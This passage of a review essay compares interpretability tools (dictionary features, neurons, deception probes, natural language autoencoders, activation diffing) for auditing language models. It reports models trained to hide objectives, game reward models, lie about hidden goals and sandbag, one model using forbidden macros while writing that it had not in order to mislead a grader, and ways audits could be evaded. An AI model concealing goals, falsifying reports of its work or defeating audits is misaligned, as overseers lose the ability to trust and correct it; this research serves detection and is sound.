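Features can also split when a dictionary is retrained. For example, a feature for poisons might be replaced by one for pesticides and another for murder mysteries. Each passage still activates one feature by about the same amount, so the loss hardly changes, and training does not favour the version an auditor would prefer. SAE features are not a unique way of dividing up a model's activity, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out, so they do not establish which mechanisms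 the model has.

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the features behind them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained dictionaries on artificial data built from known features, so they could count how many each dictionary recovered. Three of the four designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. Artificial data may be harder or easier than a real model's activations. But 71% is close to the figure for Claude 3 Sonnet, which has no list of true features to check against.

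### The features still need labels

Training produces directions without names, so someone has to label them in the same way as neurons, with the same risk of error.

The most famous feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity* is labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", and the passages that activate it most strongly mention the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum critique, objects that most of the text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Naming a feature after its strongest examples may therefore give people a false sense of security.

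Templeton and colleagues checked how specific some of their labels were by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate passages from 0, where the label is irrelevant to the passage, to 3, where it cleanly matches the highlighted text. They chose the first four features they present because these were easy to interpret, and they say the four aren't typical.

An average score for a whole dictionary can also mislead because it counts rare and frequent features equally. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately perverse dictionary. In a version with round numbers, 99,000 features each fire for one particular pair of words, while another 1,000 unreadable features account for nearly all of the reconstruction of the activations. A random feature would have a 99% chance of being easy to label, but most of the features active on a typical token would be unreadable. They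 recommend weighting each feature's score by how often it fires, which would also make sense for a neuron catalogue.

### Features for deception, and a hidden objective

Templeton and colleagues attracted attention partly because they found features that looked relevant to safety, including features for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, bias, code backdoors and biological weapons production. Changing features in the running model shifted its output in the expected direction. This was impressive for 2024 because earlier dictionaries had come from much smaller models.

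Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of such features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Many of the features respond both to a thing and to discussion of it. One, for example, fires on code with security holes and on essays about security holes, so an alarm based on it would also go off during a lecture on avoiding insecure code. They also acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete, and that they had no rigorous way to tell whether the features captured what the model was computing.

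The best-known audit with dictionary features is described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from a reward model, the system that rates answers during training, including by exploiting that system's errors. They then trained the model to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated it without knowing the objective, and three identified the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

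Three successes out of four don't show how much the autoencoder contributed, because the experiment also used two prompting techniques that need no access to activations. One makes the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the other gives it plain text to continue, outside any conversation. In *AuditBench*, improved versions of both techniques did better than the autoencoder.

OpenAI made more modest use of dictionary features in its study of emergent misalignment, described earlier. Its researchers already had the misaligned answers and only wanted to know what had produced them.

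### Losing to a simpler detector

Dictionary features have done badly as detectors compared with classifiers trained on the same activations. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported this in 2025 after using both to detect whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose.

They used Google's Gemma 2 9B and trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions designed to get past a model's refusals. Some of the harmless prompts paired harmful text with an innocent request, such as counting its words. The main test used a further 3,850 prompts from other collections, with kinds of jailbreaks and innocent requests that were absent from the training prompts.

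- A linear probe, the simple trained classifier that the next section covers, had an AUC of 1.0 on the familiar prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.
- The best single dictionary feature did much worse and couldn't even fit the training examples. Further training of the dictionary on chats closed about half the gap.
- A combination of about 20 features fitted the training examples and did well on similar prompts, but fell further behind the probe on the unfamiliar ones.

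The researchers had expected the opposite on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should have fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the training data than a probe that can use every number in the activation.

Some of the shortfall came from information the dictionary discarded. When the team trained a probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The larger drop, from 0.999 to about 0.95, means a random harmless prompt scores above a random harmful one about one time in 20, instead of one in 1,000.

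The team isn't sure what else went wrong. The model may not represent harmful purpose as one concept, or the dictionary may have missed that concept. In either case, an operator would lack the alarm they need.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested many more concepts in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Their 113 classification tasks included deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player and whether a tweet is happy. They also made the tasks harder by supplying few examples, unbalanced examples or wrong labels. Features outperformed ordinary methods on some tasks, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers suggest that the accuracy of the copy may be a poor guide to a dictionary's usefulness.

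These two studies share some of their researchers, so they aren't fully independent. But a separate comparison on 500 concepts, by Wu and colleagues, also found that four simpler detectors beat dictionary features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues add that Apollo Research had seen linear probes beat feature-based probes at detecting deceptive behaviour, which is closer to what an auditor wants. Google DeepMind's team decided to put less effort into basic research on autoencoders, but expected them to remain useful for exploring unexplained failures.

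### The case for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that all these tests use the wrong task. Each one names a concept in advance, then measures how well a method detects it or steers a model with it. A copy of an activation can't contain more information than the original, so a classifier trained on the original should do better. A dictionary's strength is that it produces a list of concepts nobody had to name first. Peng and colleagues cite successes such as finding which concepts in a headline predict clicks, and which concepts a model represents while it does addition. They propose auditing as another use.

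This argument is good but limited, and it fits the distinction between a lead and a detector. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model can't train a classifier for it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues themselves had a small success of this sort when they looked through the features that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones and noticed one that fired on question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions. A probe could have relied on that difference without anyone noticing, and fixing it improved the data for every method they compared. However, Kantamneni and colleagues used simple methods that don't need a dictionary to find similar faults, for instance by looking at the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest.

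*AuditBench* is a harder test of the argument, because the auditor has to discover something unknown. Each of its 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished by making ten guesses, any one of which could count as a success.

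With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, and it didn't use the suspect model's internals. Dictionary features gave little benefit on any type of model in the collection.

Dictionary features helped in one case. Some models were sceptical about regulating AI whenever a user raised specific legislation. In one version, the agent found this in only one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight of 16 when it also had features. The active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent used them as a lead and started asking about AI policy. But with any of three other tools, it found the same behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

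In a second case, the features were right but the agent failed to think of the right hypothesis, which is much harder than verifying one from evidence. One group of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. Features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems were active, which was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

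The test conditions were unfavourable to dictionary features. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might have acted on what the features revealed. It received features from 50 fixed, generic prompts and couldn't check which features were active in a conversation of its own. The dictionary also came from the original Llama model, so it may have had no feature for something a model learned afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between what a tool reveals and what an agent does with it may narrow as agents improve. The result therefore doesn't refute Peng and colleagues, but it means we should no longer presume they are right. If dictionaries are mainly for discovery, they should eventually outperform discovery methods that require fewer resources.

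Like a dictionary, a neuron catalogue lists concepts that nobody had to name in advance, so this is not a reason to prefer dictionaries. Peng and colleagues prefer them because they consider neurons polysemantic, but the evidence for that has weakened since they wrote.

### Neurons and dictionary features side by side

The most careful comparison so far is Shabalin and Piotrowski's *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using a few active features at a time, rather than to reconstruct an activation. To make the comparison fair, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest few dozen neuron activations on each token and counted a neuron's two poles as separate units.

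| Test | Neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving the model's predictions when substituted for the layer | Better, after a correction | Worse |
| Rebuilding the layer's output | Worse | Better |
| Readability of the strongest activations | About equal | About equal |
| Readability over the whole range of activity | Worse | Better |
| Detecting the 113 kinds of concept | As good or better | As good or worse |
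| Rare two-word phrases that appear in a unit's top example | Close to 0% | 75.6% |

The apparent conflict between the first two rows would be resolved if some of what a transcoder rebuilds has no effect on the model's predictions. An auditor should care more about those predictions than about how accurately the layer is rebuilt. The correction is a single trained matrix of weights applied to the neurons' combined output, and the neurons did badly without it. Neurons can therefore be read without training, but they need a little to stand in for the whole layer.

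Many transcoder features are near copies of single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder weights and its direction both closely match those of one neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6–37% of the dictionary, depending on the model's size, but 58–83% of all feature activity. Someone reading the active features in those layers is therefore mostly reading neurons that the transcoder has relearned. Early layers had hardly any neuron features.

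They also trained the same transcoder twice, changing only the random numbers it started from. Of about 256,000 features, only some 20,400, or 8%, had a close match in the other run, and most of these were neuron features. With a million features, the number of matches rose only to 22,000. This is a serious problem for audits, because if one auditor reports that a certain feature did not activate, another who trains her own dictionary may have no such feature to check. A neuron is the same for everyone who has the model. Wilam, who takes no side on which unit is better, lists this among the things researchers give up when they study a second model instead of the original.

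Dictionary features have an advantage with very specific concepts. The last row of the table comes from a test on 1,500 two-word phrases. Neurons could detect these well, with an average AUC of 0.988, but almost none had the phrase in the passage that activated it most. An auditor reading labels would therefore have missed nearly all of these neurons. The name of a particular nerve agent or the trigger for a backdoor could easily be such a phrase. The gap may be smaller in mixture-of-experts models, which have many more neurons. In one of them, Gemma 4 26B A4B, neurons matched 20.1% of the phrases.

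A dictionary can also separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer are active, and each has several meanings. The transcoder combined two to four neurons at a time into features that fired only for red. Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure that the model itself uses such features. Their study covers transcoders for dense models without chat training and relies on automatic measures of readability. Its results may not hold for autoencoders trained on the residual stream, like those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

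Some comparisons that favour dictionaries use "neuron" in a different sense. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which analyses text about clinical trials, reports that SAE features matched 58 attributes chosen by experts, while "dense neurons" matched five. These "neurons" are the individual numbers in a layer's activation, and the comparison doesn't show that they are MLP neurons. If they come from the residual stream, there was little reason to expect each one to be meaningful on its own. A dictionary with random, untrained directions matched 19 attributes, about a third of the SAE's total.

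Neurons take clearly less work to use than dictionary features, because both need labels but only dictionary features require a second network. Arora and colleagues complain that researchers who trace circuits seldom include neurons as a baseline, so nobody knows how much dictionaries add. They suggest learning as much as possible from neurons first. For some models, however, someone else has already trained the dictionary. Neuronpedia offers Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and transcoders that Google DeepMind trained for Gemma 3, so an auditor of a Gemma 3 model could use both neurons and dictionary features with little more work than using one alone. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) also reported work on a new kind of SAE in June.

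The audit records are hard to compare. Shone and Dunlap found planted behaviours using neurons, but they could compare each model with its base version, which makes the search much easier. The *AuditBench* agent could not make that comparison, and none of its tools used neuron labels. A fair test would give the same agent a neuron catalogue for the same 56 models, and Transluce's experience with a smaller Llama model suggests that the labels would be affordable. Until someone runs that test, an auditor with a limited budget has better reason to start with neurons, and to use a dictionary when looking for something as specific as a phrase.

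## Probes and written readings of activations

An auditor who has examples of what she is looking for doesn't have to hope that some neuron or dictionary feature represents it. She can train a linear probe, the kind of classifier that beat dictionary features at recognising harmful prompts. A probe has one weight for each number in an activation, plus a bias:

score = w · h + b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

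Here h is the activation, usually the residual stream at one layer for one token, and w is the list of weights. The dot means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding the results. With h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 1) and b = −1, the score is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and the probability is about 0.73. Training adjusts the weights until, for example, examples labelled "deceptive" get probabilities near 1 and those labelled "honest" get probabilities near 0. A cruder method, difference in means, subtracts the average honest activation from the average deceptive one and uses the result as w.

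### Who chooses the direction

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and its score measures how far an activation extends along that direction. Neurons and dictionary features also start from a weighted sum, so the important difference is where each direction comes from.

Training sets a neuron's directions to help the model predict text or earn reward, so a neuron can represent something no auditor has thought of. But the concept an auditor is looking for may not have its own neuron. If the concept's direction lies between those of several neurons, each neuron captures only part of it.

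Dictionary features are learned to help reconstruct activations, which strongly favours common concepts. Suppose tax law appears on one token in 1,000 and a particular nerve agent on one in 10 million, both equally strongly. A tax law feature then removes 10,000 times as much error over the whole training text as a nerve agent feature, so a dictionary with a limited number of features will learn the one for tax law.

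A probe can use any direction in the model's activations, including the one that a given neuron or feature reads. A well-trained probe should therefore do at least as well as any single neuron or feature at the same point in the model, on examples like those it was trained on. This is one reason trained classifiers usually detect harmful text better than neurons do. But somebody has to label the training examples, so a probe can't reveal a danger that nobody has named. It also shows only that the activation contains some information, not that the model uses it.

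A probe with this many weights can easily fit the wrong thing. The residual stream of Qwen3-32B has 5,120 numbers per token. With only 500 examples, some set of weights will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Penalising large weights helps, and testing on new examples shows whether it helped enough. Adding more examples of the same kind doesn't help if the two groups also differ in some other way. For example, an activation might have two numbers, where the first is 1 when the model plays a character and the second is 1 when it intends to mislead. If all the deceptive training examples are role-play and none of the honest ones are, the difference between the two groups' means is (1, 1).

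| Reply | In training? | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no role-play | Yes | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Deceptive, role-play | Yes | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Honest, role-play | No | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Deceptive, no role-play | No | (0, 1) | 1 |

The probe separates its training examples perfectly but doesn't distinguish a harmless story from a real deception. If all the honest examples were role-play too, the difference would be (0, 1) and the probe would measure only intent.

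### The Apollo probe

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The researchers instruct the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. In both cases they then supply the same words as the model's response, such as "The blue whale is the...". They leave out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe can't learn whether the statement turns out to be true. Only the instruction differs, and the researchers hope the probe learns to detect deceptive intent from the model's activations.

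The probe scores each token of a new reply, and the average is the reply's score. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that about 1% of ordinary chat replies would exceed it. They tested the probe on more realistic deception, including cases where a model hides insider trading or deliberately underperforms in safety tests, and reported AUCs above 0.96.

They also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled over all the ordinary replies, instead of from each reply's average score. After the correction, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies in the role-playing test. The mistake doesn't affect the AUCs, because they don't depend on a threshold.

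A probe with a high AUC can still be a poor detector at low false-alarm rates. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified statements by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8% of the falsified cases at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. If, for example, every falsified case scored above 98% of the neutral ones and below the other 2%, the AUC would be 0.98, yet a threshold that let through only 1% of neutral cases would catch no falsified ones.

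### Other kinds of lie

Natarajan and colleagues tried the Apollo recipe on ten collections of deceptive and honest replies from Gemma 2 9B. They also trained probes with other pairs of instructions, each describing a particular kind of deception such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure. These are some of the AUCs:

| Test | Original instructions | Best-matched instructions |
|---|---|---|
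| Convincing someone of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Denying known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten tests | 0.689 | 0.797 |

An AUC of 0.374 is worse than guessing, since honest replies tended to score higher than deceptive ones. The right-hand column somewhat overstates performance because the researchers picked the best instructions for each test after seeing the results. When they chose one pair in advance for all ten tests, the average was only 0.721. Among 2,000 probes that varied in layer, training facts, tokens and instructions, the instructions explained about 71% of the differences in performance.

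Probes trained and scored on replies from the same test reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten tests. So the activations did differ between honest and deceptive replies, and training on the Apollo examples had produced the wrong direction. But some of these high-scoring probes may have relied on quirks of a single test. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) likewise compares eight earlier probes and finds that they differ mainly in their training data.

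*Liars' Bench*, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, tests a harder case. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), it contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models, in seven datasets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one dataset in which a user states a harmful purpose and the model lies by denying that it knows the answer to the user's question. An auditor most needs to see inside the model for this kind of lie, because the same denial would be honest from a model that didn't know the answer. A language model that judged the transcripts was the best detector over the whole benchmark but couldn't detect these lies. Neither could the probes, apart from one trained on the benchmark itself.

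Some of the benchmark's labels are doubtful, though. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the labels in a related dataset, in which a model changes its answer when the question sounds harmful. For replies from Llama 3.3 70B, 34% of the lie labels did not match the checker's, so even a perfect detector would seem to fail on those replies.

A change in style can also make a probe fail. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes had AUCs of at least 0.998 on clean examples, but their performance collapsed when the same content appeared in another style. Training on several styles brought the average AUC back to about 0.98, even on styles the probes had not seen. This is encouraging if auditors can predict how the examples will vary.

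Kumar's results and *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) both count against a single deception direction. Kumar's best single direction reached AUCs of only 0.61–0.80. Boxo and colleagues trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations and trained another, repeating this until the probes stopped working. They found between 20 and nearly 100 usable directions, depending on the model. Many may track things that merely accompany deception in their examples, such as weaker arguments. Still, if training a probe, which can use any direction, doesn't produce one that covers every deception, an auditor shouldn't expect to find one neuron that does.

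### Models trained to lie

In most of these tests the model lies because a prompt tells or pushes it to. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, wanted models that lie because of their training. They surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said, so they trained 13 new ones that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One of these uses feminine word endings when it translates its female user's sentences into French, but says that it has no information about her gender.

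The researchers compared the Apollo probe with a new one, Did-You-Lie, which asks the model whether its last message was a lie and reads the activation at its yes-or-no answer. The figures are median balanced accuracies, where 0.5 is chance:

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The Apollo probe had an AUC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so it still ranked many of them above honest answers, but few scored above its threshold. A probe that catches 5% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate, for example, has a balanced accuracy of 0.52. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the belief.

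Cooney and colleagues think the weak hope for lie detectors, that they will be one useful audit tool among several, is plausible. They think the strong hope, that lie detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, is far out of reach. The weak hope corresponds closely to leads and the strong hope to assurance.

### Probes on large models

Four months later, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results on some of the same models. The team, at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds to detect known falsehoods. Smith and colleagues discuss this target as a simpler alternative to deception. It excludes true but misleading replies such as "Every test I ran passed". The falsehoods in the training transcripts contradict something stated earlier or well known, so labelling is fairly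 easy and the same labels work for any competent model.

They tested these probes on agents with a secret side task, using open models as large as Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. After each action, the researchers add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best AUC was 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that reads only the agent's actions. The gap was larger where it matters for an alarm. At a 1% false-alarm rate on Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe caught 25–28 percentage points more of the suspicious steps than Kimi K3 did as a monitor. (The researchers set each detector's threshold on the test data itself, so real false-alarm rates could be higher.)

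They then asked eight models trained to have hidden goals about goals the models had and goals they didn't. On five of the eight, the probe distinguished false denials from true ones with an AUC between 0.904 and 0.997. In one case, two models gave the same denial, which was true for one and a lie for the other. A reader of the transcripts could not have told them apart, but the probe did so with an AUC of 0.995.

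This is the best evidence so far that something inside a model can reveal a lie when its words don't. But there are several reasons for caution:

- **Simply asking did as well on hidden goals.** The researchers also measured how strongly each model leaned towards admitting the lie when asked whether it had answered truthfully. The median AUC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.
- **The best probes weren't linear.** One is a small transformer, the kind of network used for language models, which reads many tokens and several layers at once. On Kimi K3 it reached an AUC of 0.98 on the side tasks, compared with 0.89 for a set of linear probes.
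- **The model has to be in the relevant state.** The team trained one model to promote a fictional company to enterprise customers and deny it. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers, at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the model talked to free users, with whom it behaved normally, the probe flagged only 2% of its denials.

The researchers suggest that with free users the model may not "believe" it has the goal, in which case the probe is right. That doesn't help an auditor who tests a model before release and never triggers the state in which it schemes. Hollinsworth and colleagues say this limits the use of probes for ambitious audits before deployment, but they strongly recommend probes for monitoring risky models after deployment.

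### Turning an activation into text

Probes need examples of the problem, and during an audit the auditor may have only one strange transcript. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic published in May 2026, need no category or labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two language models together, both starting as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation:

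activation → text → rebuilt activation

loss = squared distance between the activation and the rebuilt activation

The reconstructor can't recover important information that the text leaves out, so training rewards the verbaliser for informative descriptions. The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. At that stage the rebuilt activations accounted for 30–40% of the variance, and further training raised this to 60–80%.

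To check whether the two models had developed a private code that only looks like English, the researchers shuffled the paragraphs, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The rebuilt activations became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in what the words mean.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian. The written readings mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and suggested that the model had decided the user was really a Russian speaker. The auditors guessed that someone had translated foreign prompts into English for the training data and left the answers untranslated. They searched the data and found such examples, so the readings only had to provide a lead.

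In another case, a user asked the model to do a sum with a tool that the auditors had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. Readings at the wrongly reported result referred to deception, but those just before it did not. The auditors concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. Someone searching for a "deception" label could easily have drawn a harsher conclusion.

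The audit's most important finding was evidence that Opus 4.6 may suspect it is being tested without saying so. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test in its reasoning in that transcript, but a written reading of its activations included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

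To measure how common this was, the researchers took readings at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any reading suggested that the model suspected a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met this standard. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced a suspicion.

A transcript counts if any one of its 50 readings mentions a test, which makes false alarms likely. If each reading wrongly mentioned a test once in 1,000 times, independently of the others, about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999^50) would count by mistake. Comparisons with other transcripts are therefore more informative than the 5% line. Only two of 50 transcripts of real coding work counted, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic never raised the rate and often lowered it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues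 treat the measure as relative, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

A later audit, of Claude Mythos Preview, came closer to finding deceptive intent. The model had instructions not to use macros in a task, but it used one and added a line to its script stating that it had not. Its written reasoning didn't explain why, but the NLA's output described the line as a trick to mislead whoever was grading the work.

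### An automated audit, and invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to an AI agent investigating a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, built like the model in the hidden-objectives audit. The variant's training included an invented Oxford study listing 52 supposed biases of reward models, and it had learned to exploit most of them and hide that it did so. To succeed, the agent had to find out that the model knew it was exploiting such biases.

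The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that agents with NLAs succeeded in 12% of runs without access to the training data. Agents that could only chat with the model or use dictionary features almost never succeeded. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is about 72% (1 − 0.88^10), but the auditor would still have to recognise the correct report.

The researchers knew from earlier work which layer represented the biases, an advantage a real auditor would lack. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. Those agents mostly searched data from the later stages of training, although the invented study was in the pretraining data. When agents could search only the pretraining data, they often found the study almost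 immediately, and NLAs gave no further benefit.

NLAs also produce false claims. The Decoder reports that about 64% of their claims about a text's general topic are correct, but only 24% of their claims about specific details. A reading of a passage on Korean history might name a king who doesn't appear in it. An auditor can catch that by checking the passage, but she can't check a claim about the model's reasoning this way. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might infer a likely motive that the activation doesn't contain. Claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more often true, so the researchers look for repeated themes.

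Editing a reading and observing the effect is a stronger test. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number while the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the readings, rebuilt the activation from both the original and edited readings, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. The readings evidently captured something that influenced the answer, at least in this artificial and rather fragile set-up.

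Compute limits how widely auditors can use NLAs. The main stage of training one for Gemma 3 27B took 576 GPU hours (16 GPUs for a day and a half), or about $1,150 at $2 per GPU hour. Using it is the larger problem, because each reading is about 500 tokens long, so reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens. A linear probe on Qwen3-32B adds only about 10,000 operations per token to the roughly 64 billion the model already needs. A developer could run probes on every transcript and use NLAs only on those the probes flag.

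### Comparing activations before and after finetuning

If the auditor has an earlier version of the model, she can get a readable lead much more cheaply. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues run 10,000 unrelated web texts through both versions and take the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each of the five positions they compute:

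average difference = average of (finetuned activation − original activation)

Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one text and leaves what finetuning adds every time. The researchers translate the averaged difference into words with Patchscope, which inserts it into a prompt and records which tokens the model predicts. They also add the difference to the finetuned model's activations and read what the model then writes. A model that had acquired a preference for cats from training data containing only numbers produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

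They gave these results to an AI agent and had it work out the purpose of the finetuning in 33 model organisms. Each model had been trained on false facts, bad advice, a preference for cats or a secret word.

| Agent | Broad purpose found | Most details found |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

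Finding the "broad purpose" could mean only naming the subject, such as cake baking, without discovering which false facts the model had learned. Still, no other audit tool covered here improves as much on plain questioning.

The advantage depends on the finetuning being narrow. Adding one ordinary text for every ten finetuning examples weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of both, the agents' average grade never exceeded the level for identifying the finetuning's broad purpose. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. The method could also miss a backdoor, because an average over text without the trigger need not contain any information about it. The method is worth trying whenever an auditor has both versions of the model, because it takes little work, but she could conclude very little from finding nothing.

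An auditor with only one version of a model has to choose among the four ways of reading its activations. On current evidence, a probe is best for detecting a danger she can illustrate with varied examples, and written readings are best for investigating a transcript she can't explain.

| | Neuron labels | Dictionary features | Probes | Written readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Needed beforehand** | No category, but a word to search for or behaviour to examine | The same, plus a trained dictionary | Labelled examples of the problem | No category, but a transcript worth reading |
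| **Cost** | About $75,000 to label Qwen3-32B; cheap to read afterwards | Training a second network for each layer, then labelling it | Mostly collecting examples; almost free to run | Training two language models; about 500 tokens per reading |
| **Main failure** | The danger lies in a combination of neurons or has no label | The dictionary leaves out rare concepts | The probe learns something that only accompanies the problem | The text contains plausible inventions |
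| **Best audit evidence** | Helped find planted behaviours, by comparison with the base model | Helped an agent find a planted bias about AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 | Separated true from false denials of hidden goals in five of eight models | Led auditors of Opus 4.6 to faulty training data and revealed unspoken suspicion of tests |

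## Whether labels stay true when a model is trained further

Neuron labels, dictionaries and probes each describe one version of a model. Further training changes the weights, and how much this matters to an auditor depends on the purpose of the training.

Ordinary further training, such as training to write better code, disturbs labels only by accident, so the resulting errors have no particular tendency to hide a danger. Training that rewards a clean reading on the audit tool is worse, because it affects the labels the auditor relies on and the errors all make the auditor more likely to find nothing. A developer or attacker who sets out to mislead the audit is worse still, because they can also study the auditor's other checks and keep trying until the model passes all of them.

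Suppose ten of Qwen3-32B's 3.3 million poles would reveal a dangerous trait, and ordinary training makes 5% of all labels wrong, independently of each other. The chance that all ten labels go wrong is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. An auditor who spot-checked 300 labels would find about 15 errors, so she would know that her catalogue was out of date. If training instead made only those ten labels wrong, the same spot check would almost certainly miss them all, and more than 99.999% of the catalogue would still be accurate.

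### Drift in ordinary training

Wilam made the most detailed measurements of drift by following the neurons that respond to elements of Python through 59 saved versions (checkpoints) of OpenCoder-1.5B. Every checkpoint received the same prompts, so any change in a concept's profile had to come from the model. Wilam expressed change as a multiple of the difference between two readings of the same checkpoint with different surrounding code.

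| Stage of pretraining | Training between neighbouring checkpoints | Median change in a profile |
|---|---|---|
| The first two checkpoints | About 4 billion tokens | 8.56 units |
| Just before 84 billion tokens | About 4 billion tokens | 3.56 units |
| From 84 billion to 2 trillion tokens | Roughly 20 to 400 billion tokens | 4.06 units |

These changes are smaller than they look because the unit is small. Wilam defines the distance between two profiles as √(2 × (1 − cosine similarity)). Two readings of one checkpoint typically have a similarity of 0.986, or a distance of 0.167. Multiplying that distance by 3.56 gives about 0.60, which corresponds to a similarity of about 0.82. The profile is still recognisable, but the change is well beyond measurement noise. (By the same rough conversion, the profiles at the first two checkpoints have almost no similarity.) Later in training, a change of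 about the same size takes many more tokens, so drift per token is much slower.

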